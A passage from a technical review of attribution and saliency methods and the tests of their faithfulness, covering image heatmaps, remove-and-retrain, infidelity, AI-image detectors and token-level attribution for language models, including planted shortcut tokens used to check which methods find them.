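| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

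The three basic methods did worse than choosing pixels at random, except that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Plain SmoothGrad did even worse than the basic methods on two of the datasets. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left an accuracy of 65.02% on Birdsnap and 83.14% on Food 101, less than two points below the accuracy on intact pictures.

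Part of this failure comes from the sign of the scores. The benchmark ranked pixels from the most positive gradient to the most negative, so the last 10% left had the most negative gradients, which in photographs can be as informative as the most positive ones. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods before ranking, which has the same effect as taking absolute values, all three did slightly better than random choice. The benchmark therefore shows that signed gradients are a poor guide to which pixels carry information about the class, but it is weaker evidence against the maps people usually look at.

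### Four informative features out of sixteen

To show why retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four contain the signal $z$ that determines the class:

$$\mathbf x = \frac{\mathbf a z}{10} + \mathbf d\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The vector $\mathbf a$ is zero except in its first four entries. The disturbance η affects all 16 features, in proportions given by $\mathbf d$, and ε is independent noise. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

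They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking. But the original model did use those 12 features, and a smaller example shows how. Let $x_1 = 0.1z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. $x_2$ alone doesn't predict the class, but a model can subtract it from $x_1$ to get $0.1z$, which gives the class perfectly. If $x_2$ is set to its average of 0, the model is left with $0.1z + \eta$, which has the right sign only 53% of the time, so a map that gave $x_2$ a high score would be right about this model.

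In the 16-feature data, the fitted model likewise uses the 12 features to cancel the disturbance. A retrained model can cancel it with the four remaining features, because they contain it in different proportions. Accuracy therefore falls without retraining partly because the original model relied on the 12 removed features, and it stays level after retraining because the other four still contain the information needed for the prediction.

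### The retrained network is a different network

Suppose a network recognises horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture, as one did in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study. A faithful map highlights the tag. If researchers remove the tag from all the pictures and train a new network on them, it can learn to recognise horses by their shape. The new network is then almost as accurate as the original, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

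Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems reasonable for two networks with the same architecture, but stable accuracy does not show that the map was wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) leaves remove-and-retrain out of its framework for comparing faithfulness tests because remove-and-retrain intervenes on the model itself.

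Removing an important pixel has little effect if its neighbours remain, because they carry much the same information. This overlap helps to explain why a random tenth of a photograph is enough for 63.53% accuracy. Because of this redundancy, Hooker and colleagues remove several different fractions of the pixels, expecting accuracy to drop suddenly once a whole redundant group is gone.

The retrained network can also learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. A map that outlines a bird precisely leaves a bird-shaped hole, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the new network can use this shape to predict the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leakage strongly affects the results of removal tests. It may explain why, in the original benchmark, accuracy with Guided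 Backpropagation on Birdsnap was higher with 90% of the pixels removed (59.76%) than with half removed (55.47%). Every pixel left at 90% was also present at 50%, so only the pattern of holes was new.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, *ROAD*, replaces removed pixels with values estimated from their surroundings plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed area harder to detect. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%.

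### Why blurry maps score well

Because neighbouring pixels are redundant, removal tests favour maps whose highest scores lie close together. Removing a solid area takes away a pixel and its neighbours at once. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed this without a heatmap. They removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs, then retrained. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 61.95% for scattered pixels and 5.33% for the rectangle. The rectangle would therefore have scored as an excellent explanation, even though neither choice contained any information about a network.

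They then blurred real heatmaps before removing pixels. Processing a map without using the model again cannot add information about the model, a result from information theory called the *data processing inequality*. The benchmark score nevertheless improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with a Gaussian blur and in 74 of 81 with a filter that spreads the highest scores to neighbouring pixels. On ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Individual improvements were often small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

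Total variation, the amount by which neighbouring scores differ, is a simple measure of blurriness. It explained 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy across methods, depending on the dataset and the fraction of pixels removed.

A heatmap's benchmark score can improve even when the map loses all information about the model. In a constructed example, a picture has two random pixels, each 0 or 1, and the label equals pixel 1. Some models produce a map that gives the two pixels the values (2, 1), and others produce (1, 2). If a processing step replaces both maps with (3, 2.9), the map no longer depends on the model. But pixel 1 now always ranks first, so removing the top pixel always destroys the information about the label, and the benchmark score improves.

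Song and colleagues show that a map can score better without containing more information about the model. An earlier experiment suggests the same. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed their own, more detailed method on this benchmark, but the difference disappeared after they smoothed their maps. Song and colleagues' result does not prove that blurring makes real maps worse. A grainy map may contain information about an object's location that a simple ranking of pixels fails to use, and averaging neighbouring scores may make it usable.

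### What remains of the success of the squared variants

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lowered accuracy by more than chance can explain. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Their controls, random pixels and an edge filter, did not remove solid areas, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of choosing the right area from the effect of choosing a compact one.

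Results with fewer pixels removed suggest that the choice of area did matter. On Birdsnap, removing the 10% of pixels highlighted by SmoothGrad-Squared lowered accuracy by 17 points more than removing random pixels. In Song and colleagues' bird photographs, removing a random rectangle of the same size lowered accuracy by only 10 points more than removing scattered pixels. This comparison is weak evidence because the datasets and training differed.

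The reverse experiment makes the squared variants look less impressive. Hooker and colleagues also kept only the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels and retrained, so that a high accuracy was now the better result:

| Pixels kept | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 37.24 | 68.13 |
| Raw gradient | 67.63 | 57.51 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 55.32 | 73.05 |
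| VarGrad | 53.38 | 55.03 | 74.24 |

The raw gradient beat both squared variants on every dataset, and neither squared variant beat random pixels on ImageNet. Most of these results fell in a narrow range, which Hooker and colleagues took as a sign that keeping pixels is too easy a test. But compactness would also explain the reversal, because a compact tenth of the pixels may show only part of the object, while a scattered tenth samples the whole picture.

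The squared variants therefore seem to be good at finding a compact region that contains much of the information about the class. This helps locate objects, but it doesn't show that the original network relied on every part of the region. It also doesn't show that these methods measure sensitivity better, because VarGrad ignores the average gradient and did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. The gradient fluctuations that plain SmoothGrad averages away seem to indicate where the object is.

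### Infidelity: predicting the size of the change

Removal tests use only the order of the scores. *Infidelity*, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), uses their values. It changes the input $x$ by a random amount $I$ and compares the change in the output that the scores φ predict with the change that occurs:

$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

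Here $s$ is the model's score, and lower infidelity is better. Infidelity depends on which changes to the input the researcher tries. For the rippled line at $x = 0$, the raw gradient has lower infidelity than SmoothGrad if the changes are tiny, but SmoothGrad has lower infidelity if they are large. The 2019 paper found that the right amount of smoothing can reduce infidelity, and that many existing methods are optimal for some choice of changes. A low infidelity therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which changes they tried.

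### Heatmaps for a detector of AI-made images

Online marketplaces may grant refunds based on customers' photographs, which people can now forge with image generators. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built detectors for these forgeries and used several of the tests above to examine whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for a detector's classification.

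The study used 368 photographs that AI tools had edited in one region, each with a mask marking the region the tool was supposed to change. It included three control maps made without the detector: random noise, a bright blob in the centre, and the edges in the picture. One measure was the *pointing game*, the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the target region.

On their first detector, no real method matched the best control in the pointing game. In a run with 100 edited pictures, the best control, the central blob, scored 0.680, and the best real method, occlusion, scored 0.530. In a run with all 368, the best control was the edge map, which scored 0.630, and the best real method scored 0.530. This detector classified 96 of the 100 edited pictures as genuine, so the maps were mostly explaining missed edits.

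The researchers later chose a better detector and tested maps for 200 of the edited pictures. It recognised 75 of them as AI-made. These are some of the results:

| Map | Pointing game | Pixel precision | Advantage in deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.037 (unclear) |
| Edges | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.015 (unclear) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.176 |
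| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.197 | 0.128 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.119 |
| Region ensemble (their own) | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.155 |

Pixel precision is the average precision with which a map's ranking identifies edited pixels. The deletion column shows how much further the detector's score fell than it did with the random map, averaged over the steps. "Unclear" means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

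Edges again scored highest in the pointing game among maps available for every picture. RISE scored 0.800, but only five of its maps had any positive scores. The region ensemble and the central blob were nearly equal on pixel precision. But a few explanation methods beat the best control on the share of positive scores inside the mask.

The central blob does well because many edits lie near the centre, and a large edit almost has to lie there. On the first detector, the region ensemble's pixel precision was 0.098 higher than the blob's for edits covering 1 to 5% of the picture, but 0.160 lower for edits covering more than 35%. The masks were also imprecise. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, so a map could correctly highlight traces of the edit and still count as wrong.

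The maps did better when tested by deletion. On the better detector, 12 of the 17 maps clearly beat the random map on edited pictures, and 8 did on 60 fully generated pictures. The centre and edge maps did not clearly beat it on either set. One of the researchers' own methods passed the deletion test on both sets but located the edits less precisely than random noise. A map can therefore find pixels that affect the detector's score without outlining the edit, perhaps because the detector's evidence is spread across the picture.

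These deletion tests filled the removed regions with blur, which may favour occlusion because it also uses blurring. On the first detector, filling with the average colour instead reversed the sign of the region methods' advantage. None of those differences was clearly distinguishable from zero, but the reversal is a reason not to trust a ranking based on one fill.

In a separate run on 184 images, the gradient-based methods had worse infidelity than constant control maps, meaning they were worse at predicting how the detector's output would change. Integrated Gradients scored 3.31 and Grad-CAM 2.14, against about 1.1 to 1.2 for the controls. A variant of Grad-CAM was close to the controls at 1.22. The researchers rescaled each method's scores to fit the detector's output, so differences in units don't explain the result. Integrated Gradients could still rank regions usefully for deletion,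 because the deletion test ignores the size of the scores.

### Which question each test answers

Shanklin and colleagues show that faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders even when each measure works as designed. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation is supposed to show about the model, so researchers need to justify their choice of test by how people will use the explanation.

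| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Deletion | How quickly does this network's score fall when a particular fill replaces the highlighted pixels? |
| Insertion | How few of the highlighted pixels are enough to restore the score? |
| Remove and retrain | How well can a new network learn the classes without the highlighted pixels? |
| Infidelity | How accurately do the scores predict the effect of a chosen set of changes? |
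| Pointing game | Does the brightest point lie in the region that someone has marked? |

An engineer debugging one network needs a deletion or infidelity test, with changes similar to those expected in use. A biologist looking for the parts of a bird that distinguish its species may learn more from remove-and-retrain. For an edited photograph, the best replacement for the highlighted pixels is the original ones, if they are available. Restoring them and running the detector again shows whether that region affected the output, without filling it with grey or blur.

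## Token highlighting: how words are scored and how the scores are tested

Both the scoring methods and the removal tests need changes before they work on text, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Gradients can be computed for the numbers in a token's embedding, often hundreds or thousands of them, but not for the token itself. A gradient method therefore computes a score for each number and then combines these into one score for the token.

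### From hundreds of numbers to one score

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the class score with respect to it. Three ways of merging the entries of $g_i$ are common:

- the *norm*, which is the length of the gradient, $\sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$ (some researchers add up the absolute values instead);
- the *mean* of the entries;
- the *dot product* $g_i \cdot x_i$, which multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

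Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a sentiment classifier gave these values for the words "dull" and "film":

| | dull | film |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (4, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (1, 1) |
| Norm | 5 | 1.41 |
| Mean | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dot product | 0 | 3 |

The norm ranks "dull" first, and the dot product ranks "film" first. The norm measures sensitivity, the fastest rate at which the score can change as the embedding moves. Moving "dull" from (4, 3) to (4.3, 2.6) changes the score by about 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. The dot product is gradient times input for a whole token, so it estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. For "dull" the estimate is 0 because the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding, so changing the embedding's direction affects the score but changing its length hardly does.

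The mean isn't a reliable measure of importance because it depends on an arbitrary choice of sign for each embedding dimension. Suppose we flip the sign of the second number in every embedding, along with every weight that multiplies it. The network's outputs don't change. The gradient for "dull" becomes (3, 4), so the norm is still 5 and the dot product still 0, but the mean rises from −0.5 to 3.5.

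Many tokens are only parts of words, so a second merging step often combines their scores into word scores. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the scores of the pieces, and gives the example of "ailments", which one model splits into "ai", "lm" and "ents". *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest score, and *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) takes the sum. If the three pieces score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and another word is a single token scoring 0.4, then "ailments" ranks above that word by the sum (0.6) but below it by the maximum (0.3) or the average (0.2). The sum suits contribution scores, because the word scores then have the same total as the token scores. With norms, which are never negative, the sum favours words split into many pieces. According to *DePass* (2025), a high score on one piece may show which fragment triggered the model's memory of the whole word, and merging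 can hide this.

### Baselines for text

Contribution scores need a baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that an all-zero embedding works well as the baseline, although it corresponds to no valid text. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that this embedding could lie very close to a word with a specific meaning. It instead uses the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a gap that any word might fill.

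Another candidate baseline is the padding token, which fills up short texts to a standard length. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the model's outputs for texts made only of mask tokens and texts made only of padding. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding. An output near zero is useful because the scores then account for almost all of the model's output for the text being explained. But at one token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral for very short texts.

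The mask token isn't always the best baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines and chose all zeros, which was consistently among the best in removal tests, though the differences were small.

The path from the baseline to the text is also a problem. Sanyal and Ren (2021) point out in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that the points on a straight line between two embeddings do not represent real text, so the gradients there are questionable. Their version of the method follows a bent path through points close to actual words.

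### SmoothGrad on embeddings

The same problem affects SmoothGrad. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds random noise to the embeddings and averages the resulting scores. Unlike a noisy photograph, which is still an image, a noisy embedding corresponds to no word, so the blurred model that SmoothGrad explains averages the output over inputs that no text could produce. Embeddings also lack the fixed range of pixel values, so the noise level has no natural unit.

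Two different calculations are called SmoothGrad for text. In *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) average the gradients of the noisy copies and then merge the dimensions. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) computes the norm for each copy first and then averages the norms. Only the first calculation gives the gradient of the blurred model. If two copies have the gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the first calculation gives a score of 0 and the second a score of 3.

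The best evidence for SmoothGrad on text comes from Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. They used grammar to decide which words should matter. For example, when a language model predicts a plural verb, the plural nouns before it should score higher than the singular ones. If the model wrongly chooses a singular verb, the singular nouns should score higher. They also replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only the grammatical property, so that other reasons for choosing a verb would not affect the scores. The table shows the share of cases in which the transformer's scores passed. All three methods use the dot product to merge the dimensions.

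| Method | Number, news text | Number, constructed sentences | Gender, documents | Gender, constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

Across three types of model and four datasets, SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in 11 of 12 comparisons. The test measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model follows the grammatical rule a linguist would expect. But it also depends on what the model did, because the expected order is reversed for wrong predictions. A method that always highlighted the grammatically correct noun would fail those cases. In a preliminary experiment, the norm did much worse than the dot product, which is unsurprising for this test because a norm cannot distinguish a noun that favours the plural from one that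 counts against it.

Zhang and colleagues replace the noise with real texts. Their method finds texts in the dataset that the model represents similarly and computes gradient scores for their words. It then adds to each word's score a weighted average of the scores of similar words in those texts. In their example, the plain gradient misses the memory size in a computer's description, but the added scores from descriptions of similar computers highlight it. They argue that this keeps the explanation faithful because the model was trained on the same dataset. That doesn't follow, because the model may rely on memory size in most descriptions but ignore it in this one, and the added scores would hide this.

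### Shortcuts planted in the training data

To test whether a method is faithful, researchers need a text for which they know which words the model used. Users need such tests because methods can disagree about the same word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT model's judgement of a sentence from a film review. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews could not tell from these scores whether the example supported that suspicion.

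Real models do learn shortcuts of this kind. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". To get shortcuts with a known answer, they planted their own in three datasets: SST2, with short sentences from film reviews; IMDB, with reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They copied random texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions and set the label by one of three rules:

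- *Single token*: one of two marker tokens is present, and which one it is determines the label.
- *Token in context*: the marker determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both markers are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

These copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the second and third rules, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into some original texts without changing their labels, so that no token was informative on its own.

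They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Control models, trained on the original data, were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these texts helped to predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. The results were very similar when the planted tokens contradicted the original label, which suggests that any remaining response to ordinary sentiment words had little effect.

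Two numbers measure how well a method finds the planted tokens. *Precision* is the share of the $k$ top-ranked tokens that were planted, where $k$ is 1 for the first rule and 2 for the others. *Mean rank* is the average depth in the ranking at which all the planted tokens have been found. The table gives the precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The LSTM, an older kind of network, reads the text word by word in both directions.

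| Model | Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
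| BERT | LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient, norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient, mean | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.59, 0.48, 0.60 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
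| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |

The simplest method, the gradient norm, found the shortcuts in BERT almost perfectly, but in the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens in a pair. Gradient times input was perfect for single tokens in the LSTM and poor throughout for BERT. Methods that worked for single tokens did not always work for pairs. On IMDB, for example, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the marker needed a second token as context.

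Two scoring methods can have similar precision but different mean ranks. For the ordered pair in the LSTM trained on toxic comments, precision was 0.56 for the norm and 0.60 for the mean, but finding both tokens took on average 13 places in one ranking and 21 in the other.

BERT's design may explain why the dot product fails. After adding information about position, BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so changing the vector's length hardly affects the output. The gradient is therefore nearly perpendicular to the vector, as it was for "dull", and the dot product is small even for important words. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient times input is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. In BERT, taking 100 or 1,000 steps from zero gave the same precision as taking one.

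Other settings mattered too:

- *Baseline.* For the ordered pair in SST2, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from the mask token to padding lowered BERT's precision from 0.71 to 0.14.
- *Logit or probability.* This choice affected only Integrated Gradients. For a single input, converting the logit to a probability multiplies every gradient by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. Along a path of inputs, that number varies.
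- *Altered copies.* LIME improved with 1,000 copies instead of 100 (from 0.44 to 0.70 for ordered pairs in IMDB with BERT), but 3,000 added little.
- *Replacement.* For BERT, LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words instead of the mask token. Deleting the words was worse on average than replacing them.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token worked better than the mask token because it appears in BERT's training on the task, whereas the mask token appears only in BERT's earlier, general training.

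The experiment also casts doubt on some negative findings. Another group found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time, but it had averaged the dimensions.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could decide the label. The evidence supports that fairly narrow recommendation. Each result comes from a single trained model, all the tasks are English texts with two classes, and the planted tokens decide the label completely. A word that only slightly shifts the probability could be much harder to find.

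### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For an ordinary text, nobody knows which words the model used, so researchers remove words and observe the output. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, trace two common criteria to work by DeYoung and colleagues in 2020. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the model's answer for the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

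$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone}).$$

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the answer depends on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words are almost enough for the answer. (Some researchers define sufficiency so that higher is better.) Suppose a model gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 without "superb" and to 0.85 with "superb" alone, so the comprehensiveness is 0.60 and the sufficiency is 0.05. If the review also called the acting brilliant, removing "superb" might lower the probability only to 0.88. The comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, although "superb" alone would still give 0.85.

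The effect of deleting words is hard to interpret. The remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data, as with photographs that have missing pixels. A problem specific to text is that deleting a word can leave a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. Without "not", "The film is not good" becomes "The film is good", and a model that changes its answer in response is correct to do so. The change shows that "not" matters, but it doesn't show how the model combined it with "good".

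A highlight can also do well or badly because of how the test removes words. Jantsch and colleagues replace the embeddings with zeros and keep the positions. They add up the results over different numbers of removed words and subtract the probability that remains without the top words from the probability that the top words preserve, so a higher total is better. These are some of the totals for Llama-3.1-8B, a generative language model with eight billion parameters:

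| Method | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation (their own) | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did about as well as random scores, and slightly worse on two of the three tasks. The best method for BERT may therefore not be the best for a larger generative model. This finding does not refute the planted-shortcut result for BERT, because the two experiments used different models, texts and tests.

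Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid artificial gaps by averaging over everything that could have stood in a word's place. If $R$ is the response, $p$ the prompt and $p'$ the prompt with a different token $w$ at position $i$, the score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(R \mid p)}{\sum_{w} \Pr(R \mid p')\,\Pr(w \mid \text{rest of the prompt})}.$$

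The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and weights each replacement by the model's probability for it at that position. For example, suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and almost 0 when any other country replaces "France". If the rest of the prompt makes "France" 50% likely, the denominator is 0.45 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If an earlier sentence makes "France" 99% likely, the score is only about 0.01. The score therefore measures how much information a word adds to its context, so a word the model relies on heavily can score close to zero if the context makes it easy to guess.

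### Comparing methods with equal amounts of text

Removing a fixed number of top words ignores the sizes of the scores. *Soft* versions of the two criteria instead keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the trials. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports that this rewards methods whose scores are high on average, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on the soft sufficiency test, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients (higher is better). Of the eight methods compared, only Huang and Chan's own beat random scores.

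Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.25, and another gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4. With a target of 0.4, the second set stays the same. The first set needs α = 0.5 and becomes 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Both methods now keep 1.6 words on average, and each still ranks the words in the same order as before. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

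With equal amounts of text, random scores had the worst average for sufficiency, as they should. But no method was clearly best, and most beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need the surrounding words as context or because the methods rank the most important words wrongly. For comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM, which they propose in the same paper, had the best average on both models, while several established methods did worse than random scores. They warn that Grad-ELLM suits their soft tests and may do less well in tests that depend on the order of a few top words. The tests compare methods more fairly, but they still replace embeddings with zeros, so the altered inputs are no more natural than before.

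### One map for each generated token

A classifier gives one answer per text, but a generative model chooses a token, adds it to the text and then chooses the next. Each choice is a classification over the whole vocabulary and has its own map. A 200-token response to a 500-token prompt therefore has 200 maps, with a total of 100,000 scores for prompt tokens and 19,900 for earlier response tokens. Each map also depends on which possible next token it explains. *DePass* shows that the scores for "The capital of France is" differ between the continuations "Paris" and "known".

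The usual way to explain part of a response is to add up each prompt token's scores across the response tokens in that part, and drop the scores of earlier response tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this loses any influence that passes through intermediate reasoning. Suppose a prompt says "Anna has 3 apples. She buys 4 more", and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then "The answer is 7". If the model bases the last sentence mostly on the calculation, a map of the prompt's direct influence will show low scores for both facts.

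Their method, CAGE, follows the influence back through the response. It applies any existing attribution method at each step, sets negative scores to zero, and divides the rest by their sum so that each step's scores add up to 1. In the example, these shares might be:

| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

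The direct map for the answer gives the prompt sentences 0 and 0.2. CAGE also passes on the 0.8 that went to the calculation, half to each sentence, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. For a longer response, let $A$ be the table of shares with one row and one column for every token or sentence. The total influence over all routes is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because each step can depend only on earlier text.

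Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with five underlying attribution methods, scoring sentences instead of tokens. For arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured *coverage*, the share of relevant prompt sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458. In deletion tests, CAGE beat the direct maps in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

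The deletion results are better evidence of faithfulness than the larger gain in coverage. Coverage measures whether the map highlights roughly equally the sentences that a person would need to solve the problem, but a model may not use them equally. The deletion gains were consistent but sometimes tiny, such as an improvement from 0.185 to 0.184.

CAGE also has to assign all the influence to the prompt, because each step's shares add up to 1. If a model answers from memory and the prompt hardly matters, the original scores may all be close to zero, but dividing them by their sum makes them look as large as any others. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides sentences that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept these simplifications because negative influences would make the totals unstable over many steps, and they do not present the graph as a description of the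 model's internal computation.

Many commercial models give users only text, with no gradients or probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining these models. It collects a model's responses and trains a second model to recognise which prompts and responses belong together. A third network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. The paper describes the result as observational, not causal. A highlighted sentence usually appears in prompts that get such a response, but the original model may have ignored it in this case.

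### Models that train on masked text

Another approach is to change the model so that removing a word is a fair test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that methods applied after training can't guarantee a faithful explanation if training never prepared the model for the altered inputs. They trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens had been replaced by a mask token. The share varies from none to all, so the model learns to handle text with any part missing. The score of an input token is the logit of the output minus the logit after masking that token.

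This largely answers the objection that the altered text is unfamiliar. The loss of capability seems moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Even a fair removal test measures only the effect of removing a word, so if either of two words is enough for the answer, both can score zero. A model that is good at filling gaps may also infer a predictable word from its context, and the word will then get a low score, as in the method that averages over replacements. The guarantee applies only to models trained in this way, so it does not help explain other models.

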